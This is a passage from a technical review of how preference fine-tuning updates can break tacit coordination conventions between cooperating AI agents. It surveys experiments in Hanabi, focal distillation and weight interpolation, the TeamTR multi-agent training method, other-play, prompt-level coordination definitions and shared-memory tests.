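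The results for people with AI partners come closest to showing what an update might do. With an agent called Full, which chooses its hints by reasoning about intentions, people made plays with a literal failure probability of 38.5% but failed only 14.4% of the time. With Outer, which does not reason this way, they took similar risks (40.6%) but failed 34.4% of the time. The gap between literal failure probability and actual failure rate was also larger with Full among people who had played with both agents. After an update, developers could check whether an agent takes the same risks as before but fails more often, which may mean that its partner's signals no longer carry the information it relies on.

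A team can have conventions and still show a gap of zero. Nearly 82% of the plays by rule-based agents were certain to succeed on the literal information alone, so those plays could not have shown a gap whatever their partners meant. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out. A positive gap can arise without a convention if one player tends to hint at playable cards, even when the other follows a fixed rule of playing whatever the hint marks. Fukushima and colleagues say that telling such explanations apart requires experiments that swap partners, as the four-pairing test does.

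Few tasks outside Hanabi allow an exact calculation, but a rough estimate may be enough. If the coding agents' instructions leave ten file names equally plausible, agents that read them literally would match one time in ten. A match rate of 82% would show that the agents share a habit nobody wrote down, which the developer should test before the next update.

### What these tests still miss

Some conventions will go untested because nobody knows they exist. A developer can reduce this risk by running the four pairings on whole jobs, using situations from the old team's records. When *TeamTR* replaces a team member, it similarly samples 500 contexts from the team's work before the change. If the agents keep notes, the developer should run the test both with empty memories and with the old team's notes, since a convention may depend on those notes.

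Rare situations are harder to cover. Suppose the file name matters in one job in a hundred and all other jobs succeed 90% of the time. If the match rate in that one job falls from 82% to 35%, the overall success rate drops by less than half a point, and detecting the drop would take about 66,000 jobs per pairing. A test of only the jobs that need the file would detect it in fewer than 20. *CASPER* (2026) tests language-model updates this way, on groups of related cases, because an overall average is too coarse. But the developer, or a program, still has to identify the group that matters.

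A developer may be unable to test its agent in advance with partners it doesn't control. Davidson and colleagues note that nobody can enforce a communication protocol on agents that belong to several parties. Another company may not share its agent for testing, and may later update it without notice. The developer could instead write a script that imitates the outside agent's habits, and run the old and new versions of its own agent with it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar method. It first checks that a model can do a task alone, then pairs it with a scripted teammate who behaves well, and finally has the teammate cause a problem. A script would contain only the habits its author had noticed, so the developer would still need to record how often the real agents' choices match after the release.

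## Training updates that preserve coordination

A developer who finds that an update breaks a convention can change how the model is trained. One approach keeps the new model close to the old one, at least where the old one did well. Researchers developed it for classifiers and single language models, so their results show how well it prevents new mistakes, not whether it preserves coordination. Another approach takes an agent's teammates into account during training. In the most detailed study of this kind, agents earned rewards for correct answers to mathematics and logic problems rather than for matching human preferences.

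### Staying close to the old model

Knowledge distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. If the old model teaches the new one this way, the new one picks up its mistakes as well as its successes. In 2020, Yan and colleagues proposed a variant called focal distillation, which gives extra weight to examples that the old model got right. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

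$$\sum_i (a+b\,c_i)\;D\big(\mathrm{new}(x_i),\,\mathrm{old}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the old model classified example $x_i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $D$ measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the penalty. When the researchers retrained a small image classifier from new starting weights, 6.44% of the test images were negative flips. Focal distillation cut this to 2.35%, while the overall error rate stayed close to 30%. Giving more weight to the examples the old model got right, without imitating its outputs, only reduced the rate to 5.72%.

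Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, instead blended the two models after training:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{new}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights and a larger $\alpha$ brings the result closer to the old model. On requests to a virtual assistant, ordinary retraining with more data gave a negative flip rate of 3.3%. Blending reduced it to 1.4% with the same accuracy. A developer can adjust $\alpha$ without training again, for example after users complain. The method needs a new model that started from the old one's weights, because a blend of two models with more distant weights can be much worse than either. Preference fine-tuning normally meets this condition, but the experiments covered only text classification.

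In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues extended distillation to language models that generate text. Their method, MUSCLE, is for developers who replace an underlying model and have to retrain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits the model to one task. It trains the new model's adapter further, teaching it to imitate the new model on tokens it already predicts correctly and the old model on the rest. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on a multiple-choice language test by about 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. In an update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it barely reduced negative flips on school mathematics, and accuracy fell from 30% to 27%.

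Preference fine-tuning needs a different definition of a mistake, because many of its answers are neither right nor wrong. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, based theirs on reward. In reinforcement learning, their method detects a regression when the reward model scores the old model's answer higher than the new model's by more than a small margin. In DPO, it detects one when the new model gives the preferred answer in the training data a clearly lower probability than the old model did. The training loss then becomes

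$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{regression}]\,\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. The term applies only to regressions and makes the answer $y$ more likely. In reinforcement learning, $y$ is the old model's higher-scoring answer, and in DPO it is the preferred answer from the data.

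Zhu and colleagues tested this on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO on Chinese prompts about safety and responsibility, GPT-4 Turbo judged the new answer worse than the old one in 53.6% of cases. The extra term reduced this to 28.0%, compared with 41.9% for plain distillation. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the rate fell only from 32.2% to 28.3%, and the model's win rate dropped from 50.0% to 44.1%.

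More recent methods also deal with single models. Adding categories to a classifier can shrink the margin by which the right category outscores the others, so that a slight shift causes a mistake. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method that preserves those margins. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model that answers questions about images abstain when a question has no answer. It leaves the model's answers unchanged and sets the abstention threshold so that few correct answers are lost.

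### What closeness would do for a convention

None of these methods was designed to measure or protect joint behaviour. The file example, in which fine-tuning cut an agent's use of "bugs.txt" from 90% to 31% in favour of "issues.txt", shows how differently the methods could affect joint behaviour.

Focal distillation would resist this change. Both names are correct, so the old agent's choice counts as a success, and the penalty would hold the new agent to the old 90% preference. MUSCLE might not resist it, because it imitates the new model if the training text uses "issues.txt" and the adapter already predicts that name.

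The method of Zhu and colleagues could even make the problem worse in reinforcement learning. Suppose that two answers differ only in the file name, and the one with "issues.txt" has the higher reward. If the old agent picks "bugs.txt" and the new one picks "issues.txt", the method detects no regression. If the choices are reversed, it detects one and makes "issues.txt" even more likely. The method would help with DPO. The judges preferred "bugs.txt" in 43% of comparisons, and the new agent has become much less likely to write it, so the extra term would push the agent back towards the old name on those pairs.

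Blending the weights would preserve some coordination but lose part of the improvement that the judges wanted. If the log-odds between the two names changed in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of a real network, an equal blend would pick "bugs.txt" 67% of the time. Its match rate with an old partner would be 0.63, compared with 0.35 for the unblended update. Under that assumption, doubling $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 0.2 would have the same result.

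Another weakness of the methods that change the training loss is that they compare the models only on training prompts. A model can answer users much as before and still behave differently when its prompt contains a teammate's half-finished work. Similar behavior on one kind of prompt may carry over to the other, since both depend on the same weights, but these studies did not test this. A developer could apply a stronger KL penalty to prompts taken from the team's own records. In the file example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 for those prompts alone would keep the agent's use of "bugs.txt" at 83%, while leaving it freer to change its answers to users.

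### Updating agents that read one another's messages

*TeamTR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers teams of agents that take turns adding messages to a shared text. It uses the team's own conversations as training contexts. Each agent has its own weights, and the developer fine-tunes the agents one after another. Every update changes the text that the other agents will see.

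Suppose a planner writes a plan, a solver follows it, and a checker reviews the result. To save computation, the developer records a batch of conversations at the start of the training round. Training then makes the planner write shorter plans, but the solver trains on the recordings, which contain the old, longer ones. The checker then trains on recordings that reflect neither the new planner nor the new solver. Each update can look like an improvement when measured on the recordings, even if the updated agents work less well together.

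*TeamTR* avoids this by collecting fresh conversations after each update, with the updated agents already in place. It also limits how much each update can change an agent:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]\le\delta.$$

Here $s$ is the shared text when the agent's turn comes, and $d$ describes how often the current team's conversations reach each such text. The researchers set the limit $\delta$ to 0.01. During training, the program uses the probabilities of sampled messages to estimate the divergence, and strengthens a penalty or stops the update as the estimate approaches the limit. Because only one agent writes at a time, limiting the change in that agent also limits the change in the whole team.

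The KL penalty in ordinary preference fine-tuning is usually measured on users' prompts. If it is measured on the team's conversations instead, a change in a coordination signal is weighted by how often the signal appears in the team's work. A limit on the average divergence can still miss a change in a rare signal. In the file example, the fall from 90% to 31% is a divergence of about 0.77 nats in the direction used here. If every message had to name the file and nothing else changed, a limit of 0.01 nats would let the agent's use of "bugs.txt" fall only to about 85%. If only one message in 77 named the file, the same limit would allow the whole change. The limit also resets with each update, so about ten updates could produce the whole change even if every message named the file.

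### Why recorded conversations cost more in a larger team

The guarantee in *TeamTR* is a lower bound on how much a round of updates improves the team's expected reward, $J$. It builds on a standard reinforcement learning result that expresses the improvement from a new policy as an average of advantages. An advantage is how much better a message is than the agent's average message in the same context. The average should cover the contexts that the *updated* team will reach, but the developer only has conversations from before the update.

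A KL limit of $\delta$ bounds the error from using the earlier contexts. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in the probabilities of an agent's messages add up to at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ on average, or about 0.14 when $\delta=0.01$. A changed message also affects the rest of the conversation. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, these effects multiply the possible change in contexts by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Converting the average advantage into total reward adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The largest possible error for one update is therefore $C\sqrt{\delta}$, where

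$$C=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage.

Let $L_i$ be the predicted gain from the $i$th update, and $\zeta_i$ the error in estimating its advantages. If all $n$ agents have the same KL limit and train on fresh conversations, then

$$J_{\mathrm{after}}-J_{\mathrm{before}}\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(L_i-\frac{\zeta_i}{1-\gamma}\Big)-C\,n\sqrt{\delta}.$$

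Each agent adds one penalty of $C\sqrt\delta$, for the change that its own update makes. With recorded conversations, the second agent also adds a penalty for the first agent's update, the third adds one for each of the first two, and so on. The last term becomes

$$C\,(1+2+\dots+n)\sqrt{\delta}=C\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

The penalty grows in proportion to the team's size when the conversations are fresh, and roughly with the square of the team's size when they are recorded. Using recorded conversations instead of fresh ones raises the penalty from 3 units to 6 for three agents, and from 8 units to 36 for eight.

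The inequality shows how errors accumulate, but it is too loose to guarantee much. The KL limit also caps the gain from each update at $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, after subtracting estimation error. With fresh conversations, the penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this cap, or nine times at $\gamma=0.9$. The lower bound therefore cannot be positive when $\gamma \ge 1/2$. *TeamTR* treats the version calculated during training as a diagnostic, not as a literal guarantee for each round.

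### Tests with two to eight agents

The experiments matter more than the bound for judging whether fresh conversations help. The researchers trained teams of identical 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and allowed both methods the same number of conversations per round. The coordination score reflects how often the agents agreed on a correct answer.

| Agents in team | Accuracy, recorded conversations | Accuracy, fresh conversations | Coordination score, recorded | Coordination score, fresh |
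|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 86.1% | 65.2% | 82.7% |
| 6 | 66.3% | 87.2% | 51.7% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% | 42.3% | 84.8% |

Larger teams did worse with recorded conversations and slightly better with fresh ones. The measured difference in predicted gains between recorded and fresh conversations grew with team size to the power 1.94 under the first method and 1.07 under the second, close to the predicted exponents of 2 and 1.

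The method worked best with both fresh conversations and the KL limit. Three 8-billion-parameter agents scored 88.1% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, when trained with the full method. They scored 71.1% without fresh conversations and 68.3% without the KL limit. A limit ten times looser reduced the score to 75.1%, and one ten times tighter reduced it to 82.5%, so keeping agents too close to their earlier versions can also lower the score.

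The researchers looked at individual tokens at one point in training. An update within the limit mostly adjusted the probabilities of a few likely tokens, while one beyond it could change which of several close alternatives was the most likely, for example from "bugs" to "issues".

Collecting fresh conversations increased the number of tokens by about 11%. A method that uses fewer tokens reuses the recorded conversations and gives more weight to those the updated team would be likely to produce, but it scored only 74.5%. By the fifth agent's turn in a five-agent team, a few recordings had so much of the weight that the effective sample size was only 4% of the batch.

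### Replacing one member of a team

A separate test more closely resembles updating one model while its partners stay the same. The researchers trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 20 rounds, then replaced the smallest with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Although the new model was more than five times as large as the one it replaced, the team's accuracy on AIME 2024 immediately fell by 18 points.

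The table shows the results of adding one remedy after another. All the teams continued training after the replacement, and the last column gives their accuracy at round 40.

| Preparation for the replacement | Immediate drop, in points | Accuracy at round 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| Also turning off reasoning tags | 8.7 | 73.1% |
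| Also one format for calls to software tools | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Also training on 500 contexts from the old team | 2.9 | 85.3% |

Making the formats consistent removed about two thirds of the drop, so most of the damage came from differences that a developer could find by comparing settings, without any new training. Similar failures occur in ordinary software when two versions make incompatible assumptions about the same data.

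The last step removed about half of what remained. The researchers took 500 contexts from the old team's conversations and trained the newcomer to imitate the replaced agent's messages in them until the average KL divergence was within the limit. This is distillation again, but on the team's own contexts, and it copies the old agent's messages whether or not they were correct. That suits conventions, which partners may rely on even when another choice would look better in isolation. It could also pass on the old agent's mistakes, although here the team trained this way finished with the highest accuracy.

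The immediate drop measures compatibility better than the later scores, because the other two agents had not yet adapted. The later scores combine the new agent's progress with its partners' adaptation. Within the same budget, retraining the whole team from scratch after the replacement did worse than preparing the new agent and continuing.

The imitation step covers only the sampled contexts, so the new model may still behave differently from the one it replaces in other contexts. The step also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models did on 1,000 test texts. The mathematical guarantee covers only updates made after the replacement.

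The guarantee also assumes that agents take turns, so it doesn't cover agents that write at the same time or make overlapping tool calls. In a further test, where agents used tools but still acted in sequence, the method raised the first-attempt success rate from 45.6% to 52.9%.

The largest gap between these results and preference fine-tuning is in the reward. These teams were rewarded for correct answers, so a message that confused a teammate could lower the reward. The same theorem would apply to any bounded reward for friendly wording, but it would then concern only how friendly the team sounded. The experiments also don't pair a trained agent with partners from outside its team, who may still expect the old behaviour.

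### Preferences that include the team

Developers can also use preference training to improve coordination directly. Park, Kang and Kwon, in *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, address what they call coordination drift, in which agents that each see part of a task make reasonable decisions that gradually stop fitting together. Signs of drift include conflicting goals, duplicated work and repeated loops of actions. Their system, DriCo, has a coordinator that combines information from the agents into a shared summary, which each agent uses to plan its next goal. In training, the coordinator learns to prefer summaries that lead to less drift.

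Park and colleagues tested the system on recipes not seen in training, in a version of Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen. They report less drift and more stable coordination. The experiment shows that a preference objective can take a whole team into account, but not that the method would preserve a convention through an update. The preferences come from measurements of the agents' plans instead of human judgements, and the drift occurs within a task, not between versions of a model.

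Preference training also helped in experiments by Nath and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, who used training pairs that rewarded useful behaviour in conversation. Their results suggest that the main problem is collecting preferences without partners, rather than preference optimisation itself.

The file example shows how much the data could matter. Judges who saw only the agent's own answer preferred "issues.txt" in 57% of comparisons. Suppose that they instead compared two finished jobs, each done with the same old partner and identical except for the file name. The partner looks for "bugs.txt" 90% of the time, and in those cases only the job that used this name gets its bugs fixed. Judges who want working code would therefore prefer the job with "bugs.txt" in 90% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the old name a reward advantage of

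$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx2.2.$$

The same fine-tuning method, with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, would now make the agent choose "bugs.txt" almost every time.

Comparisons like these would take more work to collect, because each one requires a partner and two completed jobs. Real jobs would also differ in many ways besides the file name, so a developer would need more of them to learn which choices matter to the partner. It would take less work to start both jobs from the same point in a recorded conversation, change only the updated agent's next message, and let the partner continue.

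The comparisons should also cover every kind of partner that the agent will meet, including older versions that will stay in use, because training can otherwise make an agent forget earlier partners, as happened with the Hanabi agents. Like recorded conversations, the comparisons can go out of date. If the partner later switches to "issues.txt", the old comparisons would train the agent to use a name that its partner no longer looks for.

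*DICE* (2026), another method for training teams of language models, measures how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked, it kept the gap between self-play and cross-play scores near zero for teams of three 8-billion- or 32-billion-parameter models. In a kitchen layout where cooks must pass items to each other, the agents also collided less, idled less and completed more handoffs. The test did not pair old and new versions of the same agent, but a developer could add such pairs and run it during preference fine-tuning. If the updated agent's score with old partners fell, the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint or collect more comparisons with those partners.

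## Replacing tacit conventions with stated ones

A developer can make the team depend on fewer tacit conventions instead of protecting each one through every update. The agents can learn actions that work whatever their partners' habits are, as Alice does when she removes the wall, or the developer can write the convention down where every agent will read it. Researchers have tried both approaches with game-playing agents trained from scratch and with language models whose weights stayed fixed. None of these experiments tested whether the approach still worked after an agent was preference-tuned.

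### Training without arbitrary labels

In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, which changes self-play in one respect. Before each training game, the program shuffles the labels of options that the rules treat alike, and it shuffles them differently for each player. A Hanabi code based on the colour red then earns no more than chance, because the partner may see the same cards as blue. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, other-play looks for the policy that maximises

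$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling.

The lever game, in which two players must choose the same one of ten levers and nine pay 1 while the tenth pays 0.9, shows the effect. Under other-play, an agent's favourite among the nine is equally likely to be any of them from its partner's point of view, so the pair matches one time in nine and earns

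$$\tfrac19\times 1\approx 0.11.$$

Shuffling never moves the tenth lever, because its reward is lower than the others', so two agents that choose it score 0.9 every time. When Hu and colleagues trained agents with other-play, the agents chose the 0.9 lever and scored just as well with partners from other training runs as with their own.

Agents trained this way would choose the odd lever even if its reward were much lower, since any reward above 0.11 is better than the alternative. If the reward were 0.2, they would get only a fifth of what a pair with a shared habit gets.

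Off-belief learning removes conventions by changing how agents interpret the past. Each agent learns as if a fixed policy had produced all earlier moves and the policy being learned will produce all later ones. At the first level, the fixed policy acts at random. In the lamp game, Bob then learns that the lamp carries no information, and Alice learns to remove the wall. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) proves that separate training runs reach the same policy if they start from the same fixed one. Its agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi without relying on conventions.

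Each later level uses the previous level's policy as its fixed policy, which lets conventions return in a form that separate runs can reproduce. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the fifth level averages 24.16 points. Conventions therefore seem to be worth about 3 of Hanabi's 25 points to these agents.

Simpler methods have since overtaken both. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, report that the best cross-play scores between seeds in Hanabi now come from a standard learner with an unusually large bonus for keeping its choices random. They also show that avoiding conventions is not always enough. In their card game, two agents must privately pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-play agents matched no more often than chance, even when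 paired with copies of themselves, because shuffling had removed every convention and they had no other way to settle on the same card.

Their method keeps the shuffling but lets each agent see where its partner's network was attending a moment earlier, and trains the two to converge on one object. Separately trained agents then matched 82% of the time. Without the shuffling, the shared attention or the training on objects, they matched only at chance level. Training requires a program that can identify the relevant objects.

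Other-play removes only the symmetries that a developer has listed. In a cooking game, Benintendi and colleagues found that agents trained with shuffled ingredients could still form conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen. Centring each agent's view on itself helped raise other-play's cross-play score to 117, from 47 in an earlier study.

Agents that avoid conventions also do badly with partners that use them, as *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out. Suppose two agents share a lamp code and an update teaches one of them to distrust such codes. If the updated agent plays Alice, it removes the wall and the pair earns 5. If it plays Bob, it ignores the lamp and declines to guess, and the pair earns 0.5. The average is 2.75, compared with 10 for two old agents and 5 for two new ones. An update that removes a convention can therefore cause the same kind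 of mismatch as one that reverses it, unless both partners receive the update.

### A shared definition in the prompt

Developers can prompt a language model to avoid arbitrary conventions without retraining it. Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general principles that independent developers agree to put in their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version instructs the model to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To identify such a convention, the model checks whether a different but equivalent signalling code would work as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. Most actions rely on some convention, as they note in the text, so the model has to judge which ones are arbitrary.

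The researchers tested the definition in the lamp game with four models in all 16 role pairings. Without it, the average score was 3.3. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average to 4.3. With the definition, every pairing scored 5 in all five games.

In other games, the same text had mixed effects. The table shows results for models playing with copies of themselves. A failure is a score at or below a threshold that the researchers set for each game.

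| Game | Model | Score without the text | Score with it | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp game | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Lamp game | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 | 8.22 | 23% | 5% |
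| Tiny Hanabi | GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 10% | 18% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

In the ten-round version, the definition led the players to take the safe 5 points every round instead of working out a code, which reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's score by almost half. Hayler and colleagues prefer this kind of failure to sudden losses from a misread code. In this game, however, the agents without the definition earned far more on average, even counting their failures.

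In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses, with a 1,000-point penalty, if both stay on it for more than one turn. The text raised Grok's average but doubled its failure rate, because agents got stuck waiting for each other to go first. Any rule for choosing who went first would have been arbitrary.

The text also broke a working convention. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs by different models had nearly all used the same alphabetical code. The text lowered their average score from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points available without a code.

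Hayler and colleagues also searched for a better text automatically. The search started with five candidates and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, GPT-5.4 took one of the leading texts and added, removed or reworded a point, or wrote a new text. The search kept the result if it beat its parent in a quick trial and no rival did at least as well in both test games (the lamp game and Brittle Bridge) and better in one. For each trial, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote several programs independently, a reviewing model revised them to comply with the text, and the researchers' software measured how well the programs played together.

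The winning text is about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It tells the model to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It improved Grok's play more than the hand-written version did and modestly improved play between programs by different models. Neither text improved scores in the reduced version of Hanabi.

These definitions have to be general because they are meant for developers who do not know in advance what task their agents will share. A developer who controls both agents can write "on means cat" in both prompts, and the pair can earn 10 instead of 5. Some human Hanabi players also state their conventions, and Fukushima and Puphal studied games from an online community that publishes and teaches its own, including the finesse. After a colour hint about one card, players sometimes immediately played a different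 card that no hint had touched. Based on the literal information alone, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The fifth-level agents, which had to learn their conventions through training, rarely made this play.

### Coordination as a separate layer

When a team's task is known, a developer could write down every part of the arrangement. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a seven-element specification, kept separate from the models and from the data and tools they use. The examples in the table apply it to the two coding agents.

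| Element | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The inputs and outputs of each one | The bug list is always "bugs.txt" |
| Message routes | Who may write to whom | The finder writes to the fixer |
| Authority | Who makes each decision | The fixer decides when a bug is closed |
| Timing | When agents act | The fixer starts after the finder's message |
| Aggregation | How outputs combine | One patch per file |
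| Termination | When work stops | All bugs closed, or ten rounds |
| Failure handling | What happens after an error | If the list is missing, ask for it |

The last row would keep the fixing agent from assuming there are no bugs when the list is missing. A line under "authority" could settle which agent goes first in the narrow tunnel. Because the specification describes each agent only by its inputs and outputs, a developer can replace the model behind an agent and test the new version under the same rules.

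The proposal does not assume that language models will follow a specification exactly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that agents write to one another in ordinary language, so software can only check a message's form after it arrives and request a new one if the form is wrong. The meaning of messages can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

Their experiment provides little evidence about updates. It compared five arrangements of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 questions from a prediction market. Three of the five predictions about the arrangements' strengths and weaknesses held, but no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

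### A shared record that some models do not use

Giving agents a place to leave information does not ensure they will use it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested this with groups of four agents and a shared store in which any agent could save a value under a name. Two of the agents needed each other's results. In one trial, the first had to work out $C_B$, the digit sum of 861298, and the second $C_A$, the digit sum of 659838. Both had to report $C_A\times C_B=39\times34=1326$, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had unrelated tasks.

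The prompts described the store as the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. All four agents in a trial ran the same model.

| Model | An agent with half the problem saved a value | An agent read another's entry | Both agents answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 92% | 31% |
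| GPT-5.4 mini | 69% | 53% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the difference came from whether agents saved their results. The lowest-scoring models could use a partner's value when one was available. When the researchers put both values in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved the problem in all 50 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48. A second team member rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and found broadly the same pattern.

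The prompts ended with an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", which also made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 trials with the instruction and in only 1 of 50 without it. Without it, they still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but didn't look again after a partner had saved something. They also saved their own results in only about half of these trials.

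The agents did not know the store was shared, so a developer who told them to leave results there for a partner might see much higher rates. The experiment also involved no fine-tuning, but it shows that a shared record depends on habits that vary between models. Preference fine-tuning could change those habits. Saving a result for someone else does not improve an agent's own answer, so judges who compare single answers have no reason to reward it. They might prefer an agent that skips the extra steps.

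A written message format also depends on a model's habits. In one version of the experiment, the software accepted only replies that consisted entirely of a command in a set format. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a little prose first, and the software rejected so many of its replies that all 50 trials were unusable. A less strict program would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. An update that made a model chattier could cause the same problem, although a developer would notice this failure more easily than a misread signal.

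### What written rules leave open

Agents can fill gaps in written rules with unwritten habits. Fukushima and Puphal found a related effect in the fifth-level Hanabi agents, which often play a card as soon as a partner gives a colour hint about it. When a program blocked this convention, the agents waited and played many of the cards later, still with very few mistakes, and the average score fell by 2 points. When the program also blocked the later plays, the score fell by almost 6 points.

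The meaning of the hint carried over to moves that were still legal. The agents did not learn a new convention, because the researchers did not retrain them. A rule against one signal may likewise leave agents able to communicate by other means, and retraining would give them a chance to develop those means further.

A developer who provides a shared store should also specify the names agents use in it. In most of the reads that Abrahamsson and colleagues recorded in their original experiment, the agents used a name from the task itself, such as $C_A$, so the instructions had given them a common vocabulary. In another version, GPT-5 nano agents often made up names such as "calc" and "temp", overwrote one another's entries, and read back the wrong values. They solved none of the 50 problems.

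An updated model may also interpret a written rule differently. The closest evidence comes from Tiny Hanabi, where the same coordination-friendly definition raised Grok's average score and lowered GPT-5.2's. The definition doesn't specify which conventions are arbitrary, so two versions of one model could also classify them differently. More specific rules reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a protocol requires an agent to set a status field to "done" when its code is finished. The old version does this after running the tests, and the new version does it as soon as the code is written. Both messages are valid, but the new version's partner starts work on untested code.

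A developer can guard against this by keeping examples with each rule, including borderline cases, and checking that the new version applies the rule to them as the old one did. For the status field, a borderline case could be code that is complete but has not yet passed its tests.
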